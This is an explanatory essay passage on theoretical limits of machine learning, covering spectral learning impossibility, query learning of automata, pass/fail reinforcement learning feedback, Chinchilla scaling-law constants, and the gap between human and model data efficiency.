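This operator is linear even when F is not, so K(g + h) = Kg + Kh. We can then look for quantities that K multiplies by a number λ. After n steps, such a quantity is λ^n times its starting value. In monthly data, a pattern that repeats every year can have λ = e^(πi/6), a complex number whose twelfth power is 1. A pattern fades if the size of its λ is below 1. Roughly, the *spectrum* is the set of all λ for which K multiplies some quantity by λ, either exactly or as nearly as we like.

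A tiny change in a system can alter its spectrum drastically. If a circle turns by exactly a quarter at each step, everything returns after four steps and the spectrum has only four points: 1, i, −1 and −i. If the angle is very slightly different and not a rational fraction of a full turn, no point ever returns exactly, and the spectrum is every complex number of size 1. A learner that knew the system was a rotation could cope by measuring the angle more and more precisely. The difficulty arises in larger classes, such as all continuous, reversible maps of a disk that preserve area. In such a class, an adversary can hide changes between the points that the learner has sampled:

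1. The learner reads some finite number of samples, each as precise as it likes, and outputs an estimate of the spectrum.
2. The adversary alters the map without changing any of the sampled values, so that the true spectrum is now very different.
3. As more data arrive, the learner has to move towards the new spectrum. If it never does, it has failed on the altered system.
4. The adversary then makes another change on a smaller disk inside the first, and continues in this way forever.

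The changes shrink quickly enough for the maps to settle on a single legitimate system. On that system, the learner's estimate swings between two answers and never converges. Gold's adversary, which keeps adding longer strings to its language, defeats learners in the same way.

Colbrook and colleagues prove that every deterministic method fails on some system in this class, regardless of the kind of computer it runs on and whether the extra resources go into data or a larger model. They prove the same for smooth, reversible maps of an interval. For every randomised method, there is some system on which it converges with a probability of at most 50%.

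Antipov's (2026) Russian news article *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?") presented the result as proof that AI will never solve some tasks. It also described the 50% as a ceiling on accuracy, as if the best possible method could only guess. In the theorem, 50% limits the chance that a method ever settles on the right spectrum, not how accurately it can predict the next state.

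### What can be learned with an error bound

Colbrook and colleagues show that a learner can always reach the spectrum of a continuous system from data if it takes several limits one after another. For example, it might first collect unlimited samples while tracking 10 quantities, then do the same with 20, and so on. The order matters because no general rule gives the number of samples needed before moving on. The table shows how prior knowledge reduces the number of limits required.

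| What the learner knows about the system | Limits needed |
| --- | --- |
| Only that it is continuous | 3 |
| It preserves volume | 2 |
| How far apart it can send nearby states | 2 |
| Both of these facts | 1, with error bounds |

Long-run averages can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in ergodic systems, but a known bound on how nearby states separate makes it possible to tell when there are enough data. If the system also preserves volume, temporary behaviour can't look like a permanent pattern. When both conditions hold, a single method converges to the spectrum and gives a bound on its error along the way. Even then, some questions, such as whether the system has any pattern that repeats or oscillates exactly, need two limits. One limit is enough if the system has finitely many states.

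Colbrook and colleagues applied their methods to monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. A standard method produced many apparent patterns, and they used error bounds to identify 17 as reliable. One of these, concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas, shrinks slowly, by about 0.4% a month. Forecasts built only from reliable patterns predicted where there would be open water two to six months ahead better than IceNet, a deep learning model, and better than a leading physical model. The new model had at most 260,100 adjustable numbers, while IceNet had 44 million, and it trained in under a second on a laptop.

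This example also bears on the argument of Landgrebe and Smith, who count all of inanimate nature as complex and non-ergodic. The ice has been shrinking, so later years don't repeat the statistics of earlier ones. A model trained on the past still made useful forecasts, partly because the decline was a pattern it could learn. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly call this a partial model for a limited purpose, but jobs often require no more than that.

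The theorem provides little evidence about human-level AI, because people can't work out the spectrum of an arbitrary system from samples either, yet they can sail, farm and forecast the weather. Colbrook and colleagues suggest that their systems may help explain why language models drift into error over long texts, since small differences grow in both cases, but they offer this as an analogy, not a proof. They also say that the failures are not rare, because scientists often study these classes of systems. The proof shows that each class contains systems on which learning fails, but not how common those systems are. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Colbrook drew a more modest lesson: "it's vital that we also ask how certain the models are".

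### What a sound proof would need

A proof that human-level AI can't be learned would need a precisely defined class of targets, made up of tasks that people actually do. A single target won't work, even if it is the complete behaviour of one person, because if a program for that behaviour exists, so does a trivial "learner" that ignores the data and outputs the program. Even if nobody knows how to write that learner, its existence contradicts the claim that no learner succeeds. The class therefore has to contain many possibilities that a learner must tell apart, such as all the trades a person might take up or all the languages a child might grow up with.

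The hard cases would have to lie inside that class and be common enough to matter. The learner would also have to get everything that real systems get, including worked steps and useful biases. The argument about AES nearly meets this standard, although it concerns a task that people can't learn. Its class has one target for each key, nearly every key is believed to be hard, and everyone agrees on what the learner sees.

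The hardest fact to reconcile with such a proof is that humans themselves succeed at learning. If a child's development could feasibly be simulated, the simulation would be a learner that succeeds too. The proof would therefore have to show either that no such simulation is feasible or that engineers can't find the starting point that evolution gave to children.

Guerzhoy argues against the second option by claiming that if producing a human-level speaker is intractable for every physical process, then either P equals NP or life on Earth was exponentially lucky. This dilemma is weaker than it seems, because intractability describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger, and a planet could still solve one problem of a fixed size over billions of years. A proof would therefore have to show how much computation the search needs and why engineers couldn't supply it.

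To show that human-level AI cannot be learned in practice, a proof would need specific numbers. Suppose a theorem showed that learning a task described by n bits takes at least 2^(n/1000) steps. This minimum grows exponentially, but for 10,000 bits it is only 1,024 steps, which any computer can manage. For 100,000 bits it is about 10^30. Without knowing the constant in the exponent and the size of the real task, an engineer couldn't tell which of these cases applied.

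## What changes when the learner can ask questions, check answers and use tools

Most of the limits described so far apply to a learner that can't choose its examples and sees only inputs and final answers. In Gold's model an adversary chooses the order of the strings, and the learner of a hidden parity gets random strings. But scientists can run experiments, programmers can run programs, and many AI systems can now do both. How much this helps depends on what the learner can ask and how quickly and reliably it gets answers.

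### Examples with labels

Gold's negative theorem concerns a learner that sees only valid strings. Gold also considered an *informant*, who goes through all possible strings and labels each one as inside or outside the target language. *Learning Algorithms*, by Björklund, Björklund and Martens, explains a simple method that works with these labels. The learner lists the candidate languages in some order and always names the first one that fits every label so far.

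Suppose the list for the languages of a's, which no learner could identify from valid strings alone, begins with L∞, followed by L₁, L₂ and so on. If the target is L₅, the learner guesses L∞ until the informant labels a string of more than five a's as invalid. It then moves down the list and settles on L₅ once it sees that aaaaa is valid. If the target is L∞, no label ever contradicts the first guess. The method works in general because each wrong candidate differs from the target on some string, which the informant eventually labels. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the target, so the learner changes its guess finitely many times.

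For regular languages, finding the smallest finite automaton that fits a set of labelled strings is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest. Gold later found a method that runs in polynomial time, but it needs certain informative strings, and until they arrive it usually memorises the valid examples. The set of informative strings can be small, but the informant may take arbitrarily long to present them, a delay that a learner could avoid by asking about those strings directly.

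### Learning a lamp by pressing its buttons

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) studies a learner that tries to identify a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, it picks a string and the teacher answers whether the target automaton accepts it. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or gives a *counterexample*, a string that the proposed automaton gets wrong.

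A lamp has two buttons. Button a does nothing, and button b switches the lamp on or off. The language is the set of press sequences that leave the lamp on, which are those with an odd number of b's. The learner doesn't know this, but it can reset the lamp to off, press any sequence and see whether the lamp is on.

1. With no presses, the lamp is off. The learner records this as the first state.
2. After a, the lamp is still off, so a seems to lead back to the first state.
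3. After b, the lamp is on. No known state looks like this, so the learner records a second one.
4. After ba the lamp is on, and after bb it is off. In the second state, a therefore seems to change nothing and b seems to lead back to the first state.
5. Every button in every state now leads to a known state. The learner proposes this machine, and the teacher accepts it.

This took five membership queries and one equivalence query. In larger machines, different states can look alike at first. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, uses a target that is in effect a lamp, on only when the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The lamp is off after no presses, after a and after b, so the learner first proposes a lamp that never comes on. The teacher replies with the counterexample bbb. The proposed machine treats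 one b as equivalent to no presses, but a further bb turns the lamp on only if b was pressed first. The learner therefore adds a state for b and keeps bb as a test for other states. It needs only one more counterexample to find all four states.

There are about 10^430 ways to fill in the diagram of a machine with 100 states and two buttons. By the bounds in the notes, a learner can identify the machine with at most 100 proposals and about 31,000 membership queries, if no counterexample is longer than 1,000 presses. A learner that sees only random labeled strings is much worse off, because Kearns and Valiant's encryption argument in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* also applies to finite automata.

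The learner needs both kinds of question. A lock that opens for a single 100-bit password is a small finite automaton, yet finding the password with membership queries alone could take 2^100 tries. One equivalence query is enough to find it, because if the learner proposes a lock that never opens, the only possible counterexample is the password. But equivalence queries alone aren't enough for finite automata in general, as Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* without relying on any unproved assumption.

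A teacher who can judge a proposed machine presumably knows the right one and could hand it over. Björklund and colleagues raise this objection and reply that some practical settings come close to having such a teacher, such as testing a system whose internals engineers can't see. Random tests can also replace the teacher if a small error is acceptable. With at most 100 proposals, testing each on about 920 random labeled strings is enough to keep the final error at or below 1% with 99% confidence.

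Some things remain unlearnable even when the learner can ask questions. Cryptographers designed AES to withstand attackers who choose which messages are encrypted, so a learner that can query the cipher is still expected to fail.

Tools can get around some limits completely. The lower bound on errors about birthdays applies to a model that answers from memory, but a model with a search engine can look the date up. Similarly, a model that can run code can get around the limit for noise-free parity. These gains are in addition to the computing power a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps.

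### Trying until a check succeeds

A system can also propose an answer and pass it to a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether the answer is correct. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker is sound for the exact statement it checks. A test suite usually isn't sound, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. Its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for 100 tries and 99.3% for 500. A sound verifier lets the system discard the failures and return a correct answer. Without one, the system may have no way to tell which of its 500 answers are right, and only about five will be. Choosing the most common answer won't help if the model makes one particular mistake more than 1% of the time.

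This arithmetic holds only if the model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each try. If it always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the other 99, its average success rate is also 1%, but 500 tries solve no more problems than one. Small flaws in the verifier also matter a great deal. Because the model produces 99 wrong answers for every right one, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones will accept about as many wrong answers as right ones, however many tries the model gets.

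The learner also has to be reasonably good at proposing answers. Checking a 256-bit AES key against a few known messages takes an instant, but a random guess has about a one in 10^77 chance of being right. Search is useful when training has already made the right answer likely enough to turn up in a feasible number of tries.

Checking each step helps even more than checking only at the end. The system in the opening section that failed on 1% of steps finished 0.7% of its 500-step projects. If its failures are random and it can check each step and redo a failed one once, the chance of failing a step drops to one in 10,000, and it finishes 95% of the projects.

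### What a pass or a fail can teach

Developers also use verifiers in training. In a simple form of *reinforcement learning*, the model writes an attempt, the verifier marks it as a pass or a fail, and training makes passing attempts more likely. Zhimin Zhao points out that such a mark reveals little about a program. A fail shows only that the program has an error somewhere, whereas a compiler can identify the faulty line.

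If attempts pass with probability p, the average information in one mark is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail check gives the learner the most information at a 50% pass rate, where each result provides 1 bit on average. At a 1% pass rate the average is about 0.08 bits, because the learner nearly always gets the failure it expected. At 0.1% it is about 0.01 bits, and if the learner never passes, it is zero.

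Ordinary training on text provides far more information than reinforcement learning. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model can gain up to 16 bits from each token early in ordinary training and a few bits later. In reinforcement learning, a 100,000-token attempt with a 1% chance of passing provides 0.08 bits, or less than one bit per million tokens. Ord concludes that on long tasks, reinforcement learning gets about a millionth as much information from each unit of computation. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that writing a long attempt is also much less efficient than processing the same amount of existing text, because the model has to produce its tokens one after another.

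Pass/fail rewards are a very inefficient way to teach a large body of unrelated facts. A million attempts with a 50% pass rate provide at most a million bits, equivalent to about 20,000 words of uncompressed text. But these rewards can be effective if the model already has most of what it needs. Identifying the best of 1,024 methods takes only 10 bits, which requires at least 124 attempts at a 1% pass rate. This may largely explain why such training works so well on models already trained on trillions of tokens.

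The one-bit limit also applies only to the mark itself. A model receives more information from outside if it runs its program during an attempt and reads the error messages, or if it gets separate marks for its intermediate steps. As with hidden parities, marking the steps can make an otherwise intractable problem manageable.

### Adding abilities or sharpening them

If pass/fail training mostly selects among things a model can already do, it might make the model more reliable without making it able to do anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by allowing many tries per problem. The trained models solved more problems than the base models they started from when given one try, but fewer when given a large number of tries.

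An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance per try of solving each of 100 problems, while the trained model always solves 70 of them and never the other 30. With one try per problem, the base model solves about one problem and the trained model solves 70. With 500 tries per problem, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model still solves 70.

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found opposing evidence. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed however many tries it had. Zhao cites further results, which are mixed. Chu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can help a model generalize to new variations of a task, while training on worked examples mostly leads it to memorize, although reinforcement learning needed such examples to get started.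 Cui and colleagues (2025) found that during reinforcement learning, models gradually commit to a narrower range of answers and lose the ability to explore. Yao Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that the stronger of two models before reinforcement learning can be the weaker one afterwards.

The dispute is partly about words. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million tries, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allows 500 tries. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. One could call this sharpening 20 old abilities or adding a new one, but for a forecaster, the model can now do something it practically never did before.

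The sharpening view is right that training can't start if the model never succeeds, because the marks then carry no information. In that case, developers need easier versions of the task, marks for partial progress, or examples from someone who can already do it.

### Five levels of feedback

Zhao argues that the feedback available on a task predicts the returns to scaling better than any property of the model does, and ranks tasks on five levels.

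| Level | Feedback | Example | Expected result of scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, because rival answers look the same whatever the learner does | A measure that rises equally with real improvement and with gaming | No progress |
| 1 | Adversarial, because the target shifts in response to the learner | Ranking web pages whose owners adapt to the ranking | Unstable |
| 2 | Noisy but informative | Spam detection | Depends on the amount of data |
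| 3 | One-sided, because errors eventually show up but nothing confirms success | Testing a program | Improvement without confirmation |
| 4 | An immediate and exact check of every answer | Formal proof | Predictable progress |

Four questions determine a task's level before training. Can any form of interaction distinguish the rival answers? Does the data distribution stay fixed while the learner improves? Does the learner get evidence both for and against its answers? Can it have every answer checked exactly and at once? Zhao predicts that, for the same model design and amount of data, performance should improve more predictably with scale on higher-level tasks. A systematic violation of this order would count against the theory.

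The levels are rough. Zhao puts the halting problem on Level 0, but if a program halts, running it will eventually show that, which is closer to the one-sided evidence of Level 3. A task can also change level when someone builds a better way to check answers, as happened with proof checkers in parts of mathematics.

### Unsolved problems and freelance jobs

Mathematics with machine-checked proofs is the clearest example of Level 4. Exact checks can make a system useful even when its success rate is low. Suppose a model can prove 10% of the open problems it attempts. That is very useful if a computer can pick out the correct proofs, and much less so if experts have to read every attempt.

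A proof checker catches even a wrong sign if the argument depends on it. But it can't check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, so people still have to compare the two.

Most mathematical papers, however, don't include a machine-checkable proof. A reader may find an error in an ordinary written proof, but finding none doesn't guarantee that the proof is right. This case is closer to Level 3, although practice on problems with exact checks may carry over to problems without them.

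Paid work is a harder test because people have to judge most of it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and people judged whether a client would find each result at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Later models can be compared against that score, but it doesn't show what AI can do now.

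These projects are at about Level 2 because human judgement is slow and people disagree. A rapid rise from the baseline would show that AI can improve quickly at work that has no exact check. Anyone who expected such progress only in mathematics and programming would have to explain the rise. It might happen because a computer can check parts of many projects, such as whether a file opens or a drawing has the right dimensions, or because skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other work.

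Such a rise would not contradict Zhao's prediction, which concerns how predictable improvement is, not how fast it is. A proper test would track several tasks at each level across many models and compare how far each result fell from the trend.

### When the world is slow to answer

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. A proof checker can respond in seconds, but a new crop takes a season to grow. If an agent has to learn how a slow process like crop growth works, faster computers may not help it much.

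Their environment has finitely many states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem then shows that the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

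√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals at a time. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with some unknown probability. We let it choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens at most 30 times, or more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the more likely one. If we repeat this with other numbers in place of 30, we can estimate roughly how often the door opens from the number at which the robot changes its choice. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 11 percentage points when n is 51, and to about one point when n is 5,001.

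Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such knowledge. An agent with longer goals can still be ignorant of rare events. The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The more experience an agent had, the longer the goals it could reach and the more accurate the model the researchers could extract from its choices. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

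They conclude that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. If nobody can learn that model in advance, the agent has to learn while it acts, and the speed at which it can interact with the world limits how fast it learns.

Query learning has a similar bottleneck. Balcazar describes getting counterexamples for finite automata as inherently sequential, since a learner must see what was wrong with one proposal before it can make a better one. If each counterexample took a week, the 100 proposals allowed for a 100-state machine could take almost two years, however fast the learner's computer was.

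The theorem covers fully observable environments with fixed rules, and Richens and colleagues expect the constraints to be stronger in more realistic ones. But the theorem doesn't require the agent to gain its knowledge by acting. Text, scientific records and simulators contain a great deal about how the world works, and a model can learn from them as fast as its hardware allows. Slow interaction limits an agent only where these sources lack the needed information, such as the effects of an untested drug or customers' reactions to a new kind of product. An agent can run many trials at once, but it can't design the second round until the first has finished.

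## Reading growth from scaling laws and the human data gap

No theorem in the earlier sections shows how fast real systems improve. To estimate this, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, to the results. Forecasters use these formulas to predict how larger models will perform, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has used one to argue that people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way than machines.

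### Three sources of loss

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants. The loss uses natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 of the bits in earlier sections. Each term has its own meaning:

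- E is the *irreducible loss*. Text is partly unpredictable, and even an ideal predictor would have this much loss.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that remains because no setting of N weights matches the ideal predictor, even with unlimited data.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps.

The second term therefore reflects representability, while the third reflects both sample complexity and computation. Learning theory suggests this split but doesn't determine the constants. Results on two-layer networks and gradient descent pointed to exponents of about one half, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. At that data exponent, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

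Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger, trained on less data with the same amount of computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rechecked this advice and found that it is still sound.

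### Exponents from dimensions

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) offers an explanation for why loss follows a power law. The explanation is based on the *intrinsic dimension* of the data, which is the number of independent ways in which examples vary. Photographs of one cup on a turntable each have thousands of pixels but differ only in the angle, so their intrinsic dimension is 1.

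1. A network with N weights can divide a d-dimensional space of examples into about N cells. The side s of each cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Within a cell, a ReLU network approximates the target with a flat piece. A smooth target curves away from this piece by an amount proportional to s².
3. The squared error is proportional to s⁴. The extra loss in predicting text behaves the same way when errors are small.
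4. The size term is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), which makes α about 4/d.

Cutting this term 16-fold means halving the side of every cell. That takes 16 times as many weights in four dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). The typical distance from a new case to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent is also inversely proportional to d. They also identify a second regime, in which the model's size is fixed and data become plentiful. In that regime, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/D, whatever the dimension.

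Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 input features. They estimated the dimension separately, using the distances from each example's internal representation to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in a quarter of cases in two dimensions, but in one case in 1,000 in ten dimensions. The estimates matched 4/α almost exactly.

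Language was a much worse fit. The exponent reported at the time, 0.076, implied a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. Their theory allows this because the exponent α can exceed 4/d when the target has extra structure, but 4/d is then only a lower limit on α. The exponent also depends on how researchers fit the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 0.34 would imply a dimension of only 12. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

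Barkeshli and colleagues also found power laws where a popular explanation predicts none. They trained small transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points. Neither the walks nor the network contained a power law, yet the loss followed a power law in both model size and the amount of training data.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the data exponent for text from two measurements. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, as n^(−b). A model can use a token at that distance only if the correlation exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√D, so the usable distance grows as D^(1/(2b)). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as the context gets longer, as n^(−g). Together they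 give an exponent of g/(2b), with no free parameters. The predictions matched the measured curves for two kinds of transformer on a collection of children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues describe theirs as the first theory to do this for modern language models on natural text, but both collections are tiny compared with the training data of leading models.

*A Horizon-Dependent Intrinsic-Dimension Theory of Scaling for Biological Forecasting* (2026) extends the dimension argument to systems that change over time. In a chaotic system, small differences grow, so a forecast further ahead depends on finer details of the present. The effective dimension d therefore rises with the forecast horizon, and the size exponent 4/d falls. If d rises from 4 to 8, cutting the size term tenfold takes 100 times as many weights instead of 10. The irreducible loss can also change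 with the horizon. In 300 training runs on three simulated chaotic systems, one direct check gave an exponent of 4.52 where the theory predicted 4. This matters for forecasts of AI progress because a scaling law measured at one horizon, such as next week's weather, may not hold at a longer one.

### What infinite size would save

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss. The formula gives a limit on this saving, and we can work it out for Chinchilla. If N is infinite, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow until it equals the old size and data terms combined, and the saving is

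((A/N^α + B/D^β) / (B/D^β))^(1/β).

With the published constants, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Their sum is 1.51 times the data term, and 1.51^(1/0.28) is about 4.4. An infinitely large model would need about 320 billion tokens, which is 1.4 trillion divided by 4.4.

These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the printed formula even less accurate. Their refit gives A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

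| Constants | Size term | Data term | Data saved by infinite size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, as printed | 0.083 | 0.163 | 4.4 times |
| 2022, unrounded | 0.085 | 0.142 | 5.2 times |
| 2024 refit | 0.081 | 0.075 | 7.4 times |

The three fits describe nearly the same experiments, so the answer is sensitive to small errors in the constants. But the saving is less than tenfold in all three.

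A similar limit applies at any scale if developers divide their computation optimally between model size and data. At that optimum, the size term is β/α times the data term, so an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). This factor is about 8.5 with the 2022 constants and 7.1 with the refit.

The formula's weakest assumption is that model size and data contribute separately to the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the formula often fits much worse than other methods and lacks strong theoretical support. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which size and data interact. This formula extrapolated better in most comparisons, and in one it cut the error on the most distant predictions to about a sixth. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and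 found that its predictions got worse for larger runs. The factor of seven or eight is a rough guide, not a bound, because an infinitely large model is as far as possible from the fitted runs.

### Low loss and high ability

In the refit, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is the irreducible part, E. E measures how unpredictable text is, not how capable its best predictor would be, so the remaining 8% of the loss doesn't measure how much capability language models have left to gain.

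Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right has to factor each number to predict what comes next. Given the number, the factors involve almost no uncertainty, so they add almost nothing to E. To reach E on this page, a model would need an ability the author didn't have. On ordinary pages, much of E comes from arbitrary choices, such as which name a novelist gives a character, and failing to guess these hardly limits anyone's ability.

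E also applies only to one distribution of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. A model can improve by practicing with a verifier or using tools without getting better at predicting web text. The fitted E may also include real patterns that take too much computation for current models to find, such as those in a cipher's output.

Small improvements in average loss can accompany large changes in skill. If one token in 1,000 is the crucial step in an argument, raising its probability from 1% to 90% lowers the average loss by only 0.0045, or about 0.2%. The same improvement could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation, so even a forecaster who knew the future loss exactly wouldn't know which of these would happen.

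Even steady progress on the right tokens can look sudden. A 50-step calculation succeeds about 0.5% of the time at 90% accuracy per step, 8% at 95% and 61% at 99%. The scaling law doesn't give a model's accuracy on those steps or show how that accuracy changes with loss, so someone has to measure both to predict when the model will do the whole calculation reliably.

### A child's 200 million words

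In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that models have improved mainly through more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much better at learning from it. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, though the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion.

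Patel gives similar comparisons for physical skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if we count the previous 16 years as practice, Patel estimates that the teenager has used a thousandth or less of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed. People learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to learn complex, open-ended work.

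The gap remains after a model has read most of the internet. Developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading instructions, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that openly available models are only four months behind the best closed ones. He takes the short delay as evidence that data drive progress, because rivals can collect data from a public model's answers but can't copy its developer's training tricks. This evidence is weak because methods also spread through publications and staff who change jobs.

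Patel then considers whether size explains the difference. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. If one synapse corresponds to one weight, the brain is 20 times larger. Patel estimates that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold, close to the factor of 8.5 calculated above. With the refit, a model 20 times larger than the optimum would need about a quarter of the data. Patel concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

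This argument is convincing against the claim that larger versions of the same models will learn as efficiently as people. But it compares models at equal loss, and people are much worse than language models at guessing the next token, so a child doesn't reach Chinchilla's loss after 200 million tokens. By the refit, an infinitely large model trained on that much text would have a loss of about 3.7, and would typically give the right token a probability of 2% instead of Chinchilla's 14%. Nobody knows how much of a child's understanding is compatible with a loss that high. The training runs behind the formula also mostly used each piece of text about once, so the formula doesn't cover a learner that goes over the same experience repeatedly.

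### Four objections to the comparison

People may start with an advantage, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain. Patel replies that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to store the terabytes of weights in a leading model. (At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, it is only 0.75 gigabytes.) So people can't inherit a large body of knowledge, but they could inherit an inductive bias, which can be short and still save a great deal of data. Patel suggests something similar, that evolution found good settings and goals for learning. If so, the gap exists because people have a better learning method, and engineers might find one too. Patel's stronger reply is that evolution may explain why a model needs its first trillions of tokens, but a trained model still needs far more examples than an educated person to learn one more skill.

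Children also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this adds up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, but the figure depends heavily on how one converts sight into tokens. By a common estimate, one retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or about 4 × 10^15 bits over 18 years of waking life. That is more than the 1.6 × 10^15 bits needed to store 100 trillion tokens at 16 bits each. But most of this sensory data is repetitive, and Patel points out that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who use sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Sensory data probably explains little of the gap in reasoning, though it could explain much of the gap in driving.

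A third objection is that models also learn after training. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar notation in a prompt, a model can often use it correctly at once, with no change to its weights. On this view, training on trillions of tokens produced an efficient learner, and it is fair to compare that learner with an educated adult. This is a good reason not to describe current systems as slow learners in general. But what a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends unless something saves it, while a person's skills build up over years.

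Patel largely accepts the last objection, which concerns cost. A person who had to read every public program before writing one would never be worth training, but a model can do this once and then serve everyone. If 100 million people use a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, it has read only a million tokens per user. Poor sample efficiency therefore doesn't prevent AI from automating common tasks.

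The human data gap matters more when the examples don't exist. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay, cites psychotherapy, where privacy leaves almost no recordings to learn from, and business negotiations behind closed doors. The essay also compares AlphaStar, a program that reached a high level at the video game StarCraft II after 60,000 years of simulated play, with a professional whose playing time it deliberately overestimates at 23 years. AlphaStar had played more than 2,500 times as much, but opponents could still change their tactics faster than it could adapt.

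The essay inferred from such gaps that the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 was below one in 1,000. It argued in part that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That premise no longer holds, because in November 2026, as Williams reported, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof showed that a system can help make major discoveries while learning far less efficiently than people. The point about missing data stands, but it does not support so low a probability.

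### How little data could be enough

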